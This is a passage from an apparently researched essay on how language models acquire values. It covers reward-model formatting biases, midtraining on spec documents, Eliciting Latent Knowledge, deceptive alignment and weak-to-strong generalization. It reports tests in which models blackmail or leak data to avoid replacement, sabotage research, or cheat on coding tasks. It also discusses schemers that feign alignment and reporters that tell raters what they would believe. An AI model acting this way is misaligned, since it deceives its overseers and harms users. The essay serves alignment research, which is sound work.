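Correcting for length works because researchers know to look for it. Zhang and colleagues describe an attempt to retrain a reward model against several known biases, but formatting was not one of them. The retrained model still preferred bold text in 77.5 percent of otherwise identical pairs, down from 95.5 percent, and its preference for lists rose from 68.5 to 84 percent.

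Some newer methods search for biases without researchers listing them in advance. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. In RewardBench 2, it found length and formatting, along with apologetic refusals in the safety questions and a teacherly opening in the mathematics questions. A reward model can therefore score well on parts of this benchmark by relying on such cues, even though developers use it to check their bias corrections.

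*RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from the reward model instead. It generates possible explanations for the scores of 50 pairs of answers, tests each explanation by changing the answers, and keeps those that pass. This identified six likely biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Further training against them improved three reward models on two tests of bias. *BiasReducer* (2026) learns which attributes affect a reward model's scores and edits the reward head for each new dataset, with average gains of 7 to 18 percentage points on three benchmarks.

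These methods add to the list of known rivals but cannot show that it is complete. Lamparth and colleagues make the same point about their own proposal, which can rule out a shift to another feature only if researchers measure that feature. Some candidates are hard to spot in individual answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), for example, found differences in values by comparing reward models built on Llama with those built on Gemma.

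Independent checks of quality can reveal a problem even when nobody has identified which other feature is being rewarded. In mathematics, developers can tell that a reward has gone wrong if the number of correct answers falls. For honesty on disputed questions or advice about someone's life, they often have only another person's judgement, which may have the same bias as the original ratings.

Researchers may also be unable to remove a rival they have identified. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the direction for agreeing with the user, as they had done for length. They could not reduce agreement with users' wrong answers without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems, because agreement overlapped with useful information about quality in the reward models' activations.

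## Can earlier reading decide which value the same examples teach?

If fine-tuning reuses whichever suitable concept is easiest to reach, then changing what a model reads before fine-tuning should change what it learns from the same examples. Lovering and colleagues' experiments on grammar left this open, because they did not make a feature easier to extract and then check whether the model switched to it. Several experiments from 2026 come close to doing this, using values instead of grammar rules.

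Earlier reading could leave a model with values that later training fails to remove. It could also change what the later examples teach. Only the second effect would be evidence that fine-tuning reuses the nearest pretrained concept.

### The same comparisons on Llama and Gemma

Reward models provide a natural test because developers often train them on the same comparisons but build them on different language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, ten leading reward models scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models gave these words already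 differed in the same way.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical settings and the same 77,000 comparisons. The two models still ranked the words differently at the end of training. The gap between them was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With another dataset, about 100,000 comparisons largely closed the gap, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from the Llama one at that point.

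The same preference data can therefore produce reward models with different values. But training on that data moved the two models closer together. The Gemma model came to score words like "choice" higher, and the Llama model came to score words like "families" higher. If the data had taught each model a different value, the gap between them should have grown. More likely, the data had little to do with love or freedom and left part of an earlier difference in place. Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as in pretraining data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

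### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

To isolate that effect, researchers can train copies of one model on different documents. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Their documents are synthetic texts about the model's "spec", which describes how its developers want it to behave.

In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B were given different documents explaining why the model likes certain cheeses. One set attributed this to valuing affordable things, and the other to valuing American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The copy given the affordability documents later preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other copy took more pro-America positions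 on economic and cultural questions.

Llama surely had concepts of affordability and of America before this training. The documents linked each concept to a taste in cheese, and the conversations then seem to have connected it to the assistant's other choices. We would expect to observe this if the conversations pointed to a concept the model already had. To check whether the documents alone had changed the models' values, Li and colleagues tested models that had been trained on the documents and given general instruction training, but not trained on the cheese conversations. These models showed the intended values less than the models trained on both the documents and the conversations.

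A stricter test is whether documents and examples together do more than the sum of their separate effects. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured this as

interaction = both − documents only − examples only + neither

where each term is how strongly a model shows the value after that training. If the four scores were 0.70, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.30, the interaction would be 0.20.

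Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models, as closely as the published material allowed. Of the twelve interactions (two values in each model), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had an interaction of 0.16 for pro-America views but none for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo model had one of 0.20 for affordability but none for pro-America views. Three of the models trained on the America documents were more pro-America without the cheese conversations than with them. The documents therefore often changed values directly, and only sometimes changed what the examples taught. Some of this inconsistency may be chance, because Baines and colleagues trained each model once, whereas Li and colleagues trained each of theirs four times.

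### From conversations to agents

Li and colleagues also tested the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email, learns that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends do not justify harmful means. The fine-tuning examples were single-question conversations that involved no email or tools.

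| Share of test cases with a harmful action | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| After example conversations with written reasoning (the baseline) | 48% | 14% |
| After documents about the spec, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues ran their own tests of the released models and got similar figures, but the advantage on Qwen3 was smaller, at 11 percent with the documents and 14 percent without.

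The documents also reduced the number of examples needed. Qwen2.5 reached the same level of misalignment with about 40 times fewer conversations. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the conversations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer if they did. We would expect this if the documents made the intended behaviour easier to specify. These figures don't count the 41 million tokens of documents, though, and the reduction matters less when examples are plentiful. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3's misalignment fell almost to zero without any documents.

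Li and colleagues compared a spec containing five rules alone with one that also explained the values behind them. With the rules alone, Qwen2.5 misread its own safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20 percent of cases. Adding the explanations reduced this to 2 percent, while using the same length for more detailed rules reduced it to 12 percent.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted the method for Gemini 3 Flash. The team used four tests unlike its training conversations, including one that checked whether the model would validate a user's delusions. Training on example conversations improved the results on all four tests. Training on documents improved the results on most of them, often adding to the gain from the conversations. But the team spent weeks without a positive result from the documents, and early attempts badly damaged the model's other abilities.

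The conversations once taught an unintended concept. The team had written examples in which the model asked for clarification of vague requests, and the trained model then asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" Every example fit both "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask".

Documents can sometimes control which property of a set of examples a model generalizes. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only when a certain invented token appears in their instructions. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous advice written in a harmless style, such as German or Shakespearean English, with the token present. Without the token, the model gave dangerous advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model given the same fine-tuning but not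 the documents. Emergent misalignment, the broader misbehaviour described earlier, fell from 41 to 17 percent, but the model still tended to use the new style.

The method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and some of the misbehaviour returned when prompts resembled the training prompts. Telling the model during fine-tuning to give harmful advice, with no special documents beforehand, worked at least as well.

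### Reading about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. In some runs, about 1 percent of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems in general, in which an AI chose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions about similar situations. A model trained without these documents chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent after documents about aligned AI and 51 percent after documents about misaligned AI. On questions the researchers had written no documents for, the aligned documents reduced misaligned choices from 40 to 6 percent, while the misaligned documents had no effect.

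Much of the benefit remained after fine-tuning on conversations and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose misaligned actions 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model with no added documents. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI also ended up less misaligned than the one with no added documents, which is hard to explain if models simply imitate the AI systems described in their training data.

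In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents in a pipeline closer to those of commercial models. OpenAI started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI and another on 230,000 about misaligned AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning training, which used example solutions followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering.

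On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller. On seven chat tests, one of which used real ChatGPT conversations likely to elicit deception, the two models trained on documents scored about the same on all but two. The exceptions were a blackmail scenario, where the model trained on aligned documents did better, and a test of concern for human well-being, where the one trained on misaligned documents did. Both models did at least as well as the one trained without the documents. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tests of agents, such as whether they cheat on impossible coding tasks.

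OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the subject of alignment more prominent in the model. This could also explain the odd result from Tice and colleagues. If so, the documents had an effect because they discussed the choice between aligned and misaligned actions, and it made little difference which action the AI in them chose.

### Why the results differ

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benefits of midtraining could survive reinforcement learning. Training on both documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well reduced blackmail in a test scenario from 65 to 19 percent. In another experiment, the researchers trained a Haiku-class Claude model on the constitution documents, then used reinforcement learning to reward harmless behaviour. The advantage from the documents persisted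 throughout reinforcement learning.

| Source | Documents | Training afterwards | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The model's own spec, with reasons | Conversations that follow the spec | Large in agent tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, in some runs with stories about good AI | Conversations, in one experiment followed by reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Large in agent tests |
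| Tice and colleagues | AI systems choosing aligned actions | Conversations and comparisons, some about safety | Large, measured only by multiple choice |
| OpenAI | The same as Tice and colleagues | Reasoning training with no safety examples | Small near the documents' topic, inconsistent elsewhere |

The amount of reading is unlikely to explain the difference. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents, eight times as many as Li and colleagues. Fictional scenarios cannot be the whole explanation either, because Kutasov and colleagues significantly reduced misalignment with 14 million tokens of openly fictional stories.

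The later training is a more plausible explanation. Training on the conversations that Li and colleagues used could connect the assistant's behaviour to the values in the documents, whereas mathematics and coding problems offered little or no basis for that connection. OpenAI's experiment therefore resembles the control that was trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Its result is good evidence that reading about aligned AI is not enough on its own, but it does not show whether the same reading would have changed what the model learned from later safety examples.

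It may also matter who the documents are about. A story about a fictional monitoring system called Astra contains little to link Astra's behaviour to that of the model trained on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when a test scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model then reverts to what it learned about AI characters in pretraining.

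Finally, the two sets of results come from different tests. Tice and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that closely resemble the situations in their documents, and OpenAI also found an effect on that kind of test. The results therefore conflict less than their headline figures suggest.

### How few contrary examples it takes

Baines and colleagues varied the later training while keeping the documents the same. Their models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter that favours qualified crews that have had fewer voyages and never mentions cost. Another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The fine-tuning data contained 8,192 assignments that fitted both rules.

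In GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, the documents largely determined which rule the model followed on new cases where the two disagreed. The version trained on documents about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time, and the version trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. This test has fewer confounds than the cheese experiment, because the examples fitted both rules perfectly and the charter cannot have appeared in the pretraining data.

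The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with cases that favoured the rule the documents had not taught. One model's rate of following the charter fell from 90 to 13 percent, and the other's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92 to 46 percent.

Measuring the evidence in bits makes this less surprising. The other 8,028 examples fit both rules, so they give no reason to prefer either. Suppose that, in each of the 164 contrary examples, the profit rule gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.9 and the charter gives it 0.1. Each example then favours profit by log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and together they favour it by about 520 bits. The documents would have to favour the charter by more than 520 bits to outweigh them.

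For the optimistic argument, this means that a head start for the value concept can decide what the model learns when the data are ambiguous, but even a small share of ratings that consistently reward something else may override it. However, the contrary examples in this experiment all followed one simple rule, and raters' mistakes are usually less consistent.

The effect on agentic misalignment was less fragile. In Baines and colleagues' reproduction, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions in 6 percent of cases after training on the documents and conversations. Replacing 2 percent of the conversations with ones that violated the spec raised this to 31 percent, compared with 65 percent for a model that had not read the documents. With 20 percent replaced, the rate was 67 percent, about the same as before any of this training. Qwen3 did not return to its original rate until 80 percent of the conversations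 violated the spec.

Switching from supervised examples to reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. In a Gemma 4 model trained on ambiguous examples, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points. When the model learned from rewards instead, without writing out its reasoning, they raised it by only 8 points, and models with and without the documents mostly chose the cheapest crew. Both rules earned the same reward, so the reward cannot explain this preference. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened an existing tendency to choose by price.

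### Reciting a value without acting on it

A model can learn a value from documents well enough to describe it and still not act on it. After the 2 percent of contrary examples, GLM-4.5-Air now usually chose the cheapest crew, but it recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before. In the reinforcement learning experiments, Gemma sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The Google DeepMind team also found that its early models could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

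Part of the problem may be that a model does not apply to itself what it has read. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and that Claude Opus 4.5 still did this.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* finds that training on documents about subjects such as factory farming changed models' answers to direct questions but not their behaviour on later tasks. Training on politically liberal or conservative conversations influenced both.

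These results match the earlier distinction between a concept that a probe can read and one that guides behaviour. Midtraining can make a value available, but models seem to learn to act on it largely from examples. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on examples that demonstrated only five of the charter's seven deciding clauses. Models followed those five almost perfectly, whether or not they had read the charter. For the two clauses that the examples never showed, reading the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked cases of those two clauses with general descriptions, so part of the benefit of reading also came from examples.

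## Is "what the rater approves" a cheaper concept than "what is good"?

Nobody knows whether "what the rater approves" is easier for gradient descent to reuse than "what is good", but training could favor it even if it isn't. Ratings record what raters approved, so an accurate model of the raters predicts the ratings at least as well as any concept of what is good, and better wherever raters make consistent mistakes. This is the hardest objection to the argument from easy reuse, because a pretrained network may already have a concept of what raters approve, which training could reuse instead.

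### Labels come through a person

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I’m pointing, not at my finger*, imagines training an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person puts various objects there, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. Each label is the end of a chain of causes:

strawberry on the pedestal → person sees it → person judges that it is a strawberry → person presses the button

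The trainers want the AI to learn the first step, but concepts that cover the later steps fit the labels better. If a realistic fake strawberry fools the person, the label matches the person's mistaken belief. If the person slips on a banana peel and presses the button when shown a scarf, only a concept that includes the button fits the label. This concept fits ordinary examples equally well, because real strawberries also lead people to press the button.

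Experiments by the AI don't solve this. Suppose it makes a plastic strawberry to find out whether the trainers meant "strawberry" or "looks like a strawberry". The plastic one fools the person judging it, who presses the button, and the result supports the wrong answer, "looks like a strawberry".

Yudkowsky worried that the problem might appear only late in development, if an AI learned about strawberries first and human psychology much later. A language model learns about both in pretraining, so the problem could appear as early as the first rating.

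Christiano (2021), in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, connects the objection to reuse. An AI that already predicts people can reuse that machinery to predict which answers they would give, but to answer honestly it may have to build new machinery that translates its representations into human language. Many of the optimistic machine learning researchers Christiano had spoken to expected that, with the right strategy, sufficiently capable models would learn to report their beliefs honestly, because they thought honest reporting was the more natural thing to learn.

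### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which the two possibilities can be compared precisely. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. To predict well, it has to represent what is happening in the vault, including things the camera misses. The trainers add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on situations that people can judge with confidence, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

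At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator finds whatever the predictor uses to represent the diamond and puts it into words, so it reports what people should believe given what the predictor represents. A human simulator takes the planned actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that answer.

The answers differ when a person would be wrong. Suppose a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera before taking the diamond:

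| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| Glare hides the diamond, and the person thinks it has gone | Yes | No | No |
| A thief puts up the photograph and takes the diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training data contain only uneventful days and open thefts, both reporters have the same loss. Adding examples that raters mislabeled because of glare gives the simulator a lower loss than the other reporter. If the AI then uses the simulator to judge whether a plan keeps the diamond safe, a plan that fools the camera with a photograph scores as well as one that protects the diamond.

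A reward model can fit its ratings in the same two ways. To score a confident but false answer to a medical question, it could use its representation of the facts, or it could estimate how a typical rater would react. Christiano and colleagues chose a question about a diamond because its meaning is clear, and they set aside the complexity of human values. "Is this good for the user?" is harder to translate than "Is the diamond there?", so the objection should be at least as strong for values as for facts.

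### Why the simulator may be simpler

The translator seems simpler at first because it needs only a mapping from parts of the predictor's state to human concepts, while a simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Trainers might therefore hope to get the translator by penalising complexity, for example with weight decay or early stopping.

Christiano and colleagues explain how this could fail. The simulator's complexity depends on how people model the world, so it doesn't increase as the predictor becomes more complex. The translator has to convert the predictor's concepts into human ones, which can get harder as the two diverge. For example, a predictor that represents the vault as atoms needs a longer translation than one that represents it as objects.

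They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People in this example see only the number of live cells in each large block, and recognise a few kinds of object by how those numbers change. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while a simulator needs only the rules people use to predict how objects behave.

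Suppose there are five kinds of object, each cell in a pattern takes one bit to describe, and the human rules take 5,000 bits. The translator is simpler than the simulator if the patterns average fewer than 1,000 cells. If they average 10,000 cells, the translator needs 50,000 bits, ten times as many as the simulator, so a complexity penalty selects the simulator.

The simulator can also be simple if the predictor already contains a model of people, a possibility Christiano raised in his earlier post. The reporter then only needs to connect to that model. Christiano and colleagues put this in an appendix because preventing such reuse would not stop a reporter from learning its own model of people. For a pretrained language model, however, reuse is the more relevant possibility.

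The problem of a growing translation may be less serious for language models. If Wentworth is right about natural abstractions, a network represents "the diamond is in the room" in a simple form, and the translator has to do little more than locate it. Christiano and colleagues agree that getting an answer is relatively straightforward when a single neuron contains it. The hard cases they describe are those where a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the network's internal state, but they do not argue that such cases are typical. They reject any training strategy for which they can describe a plausible failure, so they show that penalising complexity can fail, but not how often it would.

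Even if a network represents the diamond simply, it might have one neuron for "the diamond is there" and another for "a person thinks the diamond is there". A complexity penalty could not distinguish them, because specifying either neuron takes about the same number of bits. Christiano and colleagues suggest that researchers could distinguish them by looking at how each one relates to other neurons.

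### Other ways to favour the translator

Computation per answer is a more promising measure. A simulator must reproduce a person's inferences, while a translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues think a penalty on computation might succeed if the training questions required enough difficult human reasoning. The translator's advantage would probably shrink in a language model that already computes how readers will react to a text, since the simulator could look that up too.

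Trainers could also reward reporters for reading from earlier layers. The predictor may compute that the diamond is gone before it computes what the camera will show, so a translator could answer sooner. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the theft will happen.

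Improving the raters brings the rater concept closer to the truth but does not make the two the same. If the person who planned a trick also labels the result, a reporter that simulates a fooled observer will make mistakes in training. But a reporter that simulates a better-informed person, who checks for every trick people could devise, will fit those labels as well as the translator does and fail only on tricks that people would not understand.

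Consistency checks can expose some simulators. Trainers could ask about two nearly identical situations, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering, and be suspicious if the reporter mentions only the obvious tampering. But a reporter might learn to give answers that pass the checks. Christiano and colleagues do not prove that this would be easier than honesty, and they leave open whether some check would make honesty easier. If they had to deploy such a system soon, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50 percent.

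These penalties help only if mistakes in the labels are very rare. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if the honest reporter can be learned from 10,000 examples, trainers can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. Ordinary preference ratings have a far higher error rate. They suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, using AI critics to point out possible mistakes, and rechecking the few examples that most influence the reporter.

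Faster learning would also raise the tolerable error rate. But Christiano and colleagues warn against speeding up learning by having the reporter share weights with the predictor, since this could favour the simulator. The optimistic argument relies on the same kind of weight sharing to make the value concept easy to reach.

### Three ways to satisfy the trainers

Hubinger's (2022) talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* compares three kinds of model that would all behave perfectly in training, and illustrates them with Buck Shlegeris's analogy of three people who follow the Bible.

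| Kind of model | Why it behaves well in training | What its goal must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned, like Christ | It has the trainers' goal built in | The whole of that goal |
| Corrigibly aligned, like Martin Luther | It tries to find out what the trainers want and do it | A pointer that always leads to what the trainers want |
| Deceptively aligned, like Blaise Pascal | It has some other long-term goal and plays along to achieve it later | Any long-term goal |

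Christ shares God's values, Luther studies the Bible to learn what God wants, and Pascal mainly wants to avoid hell. Like Pascal, a deceptively aligned model also uses the rater concept, but only to get through training.

Hubinger supposes that a model starts with rough proxies for the intended goal, such as a faulty detector for the gold coins it should collect in a game. Perfecting these proxies brings diminishing returns, while the model gains from learning more about the world. Eventually, its representation of what the trainers want becomes more accurate than its proxies. Gradient descent can then improve performance by replacing the proxies with a pointer to that representation.

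This step is close to the optimistic argument, and it seems even more natural for language models because they do most of their learning about the world before fine-tuning. Hubinger therefore considers a pointer more likely than a complete built-in goal if the goal is complex. But the pointer could refer to the wrong thing, such as "whatever this human says" or "whatever Bob the head of the company says". A duckling that follows the first thing it sees after hatching has the same problem, since that is usually its mother but might be a person. Learning more about ducks would not help, because the duckling would still follow whatever it saw first.

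Each error in the pointer lowers performance, so Hubinger expects training to need many corrections before the pointer is right. A deceptively aligned model doesn't need these corrections, because once it has a long-term goal and understands its training, it has a reason to use everything it knows about what the trainers want. If the trainers want a duckling to follow its real mother, a deceptive duckling will do so as soon as it learns what they want.

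The performance penalty depends on who gives the scores. Hubinger assumes that training includes enough difficult cases to expose every wrong pointer. For example, if a model might be pointing at the numbers stored in the computer that calculates its reward, trainers could change those numbers, keep their instructions the same, and check which the model follows.

Approval is much harder to separate from goodness in this way when the score is a person's approval. If Bob rates the answers, training never penalizes a model that points at "whatever Bob approves", but whenever Bob is wrong, it penalizes a model that points at what is good for the user. The corrections that Hubinger expects to improve the pointer would then move it towards what Bob approves.

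Hubinger doubts that a model would come to care about the reward signal itself, because that signal is usually complicated to specify in terms of the model's surroundings. The simplest pointer would more likely concern people. This suggests that the rater concept is easier for gradient descent to use than "the number in the computer", but not that it is easier than honesty, which also concerns people and what they say.

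### How much can a tiny difference decide?

The talk also covers a second view of training, in which gradient descent finds much the same simple solution whatever path it takes. In this view, the deceptive model has an advantage in description length, because its goal can be as simple as collecting gold coins forever, while the other two kinds of model need longer descriptions as the trainers' goal becomes more complex. But the deceptive model also needs extra computation to work out how to behave.

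In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith replies that the comparison should count only the extra parameters needed to point a model's goals at a concept it has already learned. By the estimate described earlier, that number differs by at most about 50 between concepts. He compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese idea of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but someone who has learned both concepts does not obviously need a more complicated mind to pursue it. The same applies to honesty and approval.

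Carlsmith acknowledges that some concepts may still be easier to use as goals than others. In one toy example, a network stores pleasure as item 15 in a database and wabi-sabi as item 125,355. Specifying those numbers takes about 4 and 17 bits, a difference of 13. He also thinks schemers, his term for deceptively aligned models, can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal.

Whether a 13-bit difference matters depends on why training favours simplicity. If simple solutions are favoured because they leave more parameters free for other uses, 13 parameters out of a trillion would make no noticeable difference. But if gradient descent behaves like a random draw in which each extra bit halves a solution's chances, 13 bits would make one of two equally well-fitting concepts about 8,000 times as likely as the other. We don't know which explanation is closer to the truth, or whether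 honesty or approval has the shorter pointer.

A few mistaken ratings can outweigh such differences in bits. If a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.99, honesty needs about 6.6 more bits than the rater concept to account for each mistaken rating that only the rater concept predicts. Two such ratings would cancel a 13-bit advantage for honesty, and eight would cancel a 50-bit one. Carlsmith's reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that honesty is too complex to point at, but it also means that the difference in bits needed to point at each concept does little to favor honesty over a rival that fits the ratings better.

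### Which way does a flawed concept improve?

Wheaton's reply is that training will refine a flawed concept once the model's goal points at it. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about the duckling, provided that the duckling gets low ratings for following the wrong animal.

Suppose a reward model scores answers using a concept of honesty that allows half-truths, which are answers that contain no false statement but leave out something important. Its developers collect 400 pairs in which one answer is complete and the other is a half-truth. Raters notice the omission in 300 pairs and choose the complete answer. In the other 100 they miss it and choose the half-truth, perhaps because it is more reassuring.

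If the model cannot tell which omissions raters will notice, training improves its concept much as Wheaton expects. The best it can do is to predict, for every pair, a 0.75 probability that the rater prefers the complete answer. Encoding the ratings then takes about 0.81 bits per pair, or 325 bits in total.

A model that represents human readers may be able to predict which omissions people notice. If it could do so perfectly, it could fit all 400 ratings with almost no extra bits by penalising only those omissions. That would save up to 325 bits, far more than any likely difference in the number of bits needed to point to each concept. Training would then have refined "honest" into "honest as far as the rater can tell", even though the raters were right three times out of four.

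A majority of correct ratings is therefore not enough for Wheaton's reply to work. Raters must also be right on the examples that expose the flaw, or make mistakes that the model cannot predict. Careless clicks do little harm, as in Wentworth's argument, because the model cannot predict them from any concept of the rater. If the developers gave the raters the source documents and the raters noticed the omission in all 400 pairs, the model could no longer lower its loss by predicting what they would overlook, and training could correct its concept of honesty.

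## What do capable models learn from flawed labels?

A reward model that can predict its raters' mistakes may learn those mistakes along with the concept the raters meant to teach. Researchers can study this by using a small language model as the rater and training a larger model on its labels. They check the small model's labels against the correct answers and test whether the larger model learns the task or copies the mistakes. If the larger model is more accurate than the smaller one, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. These experiments are the closest test of Wentworth's window, in which labels are good enough to single out the intended concept but too poor to reveal how they go wrong.

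### Measuring how much a student recovers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the test at OpenAI. It compares three models on the same task:

1. The supervisor is a small pretrained model that the researchers fine-tune on correct labels. It then labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
2. The student is a large pretrained model that they fine-tune on the supervisor's labels.
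3. The ceiling is another copy of the large model, which they fine-tune on correct labels.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is how far the student gets from the supervisor's accuracy towards the ceiling's:

PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

PGR is 0 for a student that copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, and 1 for a student that does as well as it would have with correct labels.

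In one of the smaller experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6 percent. A stronger image network reached 60.7 percent after training on AlexNet's labels and 63.7 percent after training on correct ones. It therefore gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points over AlexNet, a PGR of about 0.58. An even stronger network did better with AlexNet's labels, reaching 64.2 percent, but its PGR was only 0.42 because it reached 74.9 percent with correct labels.

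### Language tasks, chess and reward models

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | PGR with additional methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor, up from about 25% |
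| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and above 40% for some pairs close in size | Higher when each model taught a slightly larger one |
| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | 30–40%, partly by using correct labels to decide when to stop |

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, so a student trained on flawed labels does not simply copy the supervisor that wrote them. But the result was weakest for reward modelling, the task closest to learning human values, and Burns and colleagues list the reason as an open question.

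The "correct" labels in the reward modelling task were human preferences, so a student with a PGR of 1 would have learned to predict human raters as well as the ceiling model did. Even that perfect score would not show that the student had learned what is good for people. The task measures whether a student can learn what people approve of despite a small model's mistakes. For the optimistic argument to hold, the student must also learn what is good for people despite the raters' own mistakes.

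### What the student already represents

Burns and colleagues attribute the successes to the task's salience, meaning how readily the pretrained student already represents it. On this account, the labels only have to indicate which task the supervisor is attempting. The supervisor's mistakes are less salient, so the student learns them more slowly. This is close to the claim that a model learns quickly when it can reuse existing concepts.

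Two experiments support the explanation. In the first, the researchers trained students further on the text of ChatGPT answers, without revealing which answers people preferred. This raised PGR on reward modelling by about 10 to 20 percentage points, presumably by making the relevant features more prominent. But some of those answers came from people or stronger models, so the text may have given the students information about quality.

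The second experiment used linear probes trained on correct labels for several language tasks. The probes were 72 percent accurate on a pretrained model's final activations, and 78 percent accurate after that model, the student, was fine-tuned on a weak supervisor's labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 percent. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had therefore made the right answers easier to decode from the student's activations. Probes on the student were also noticeably more accurate than its own answers, so some of the information in its activations was not guiding its output.

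Burns and colleagues tried restricting the size of the weight change with stronger weight decay and with LoRA at several ranks, but neither significantly improved the results. As noted earlier, rank cannot separate one existing concept from another. They caution that such restrictions might matter more for student models that are better at fitting their supervisor's mistakes.

### Letting the student disagree

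The most successful addition on language tasks was a confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even when the supervisor disagrees. In its simplest form, it changes the probability that the student learns to match:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.3 probability of being true and the student gives it 0.8. Plain training pulls the student towards 0.3. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.65, so the student still answers "true".

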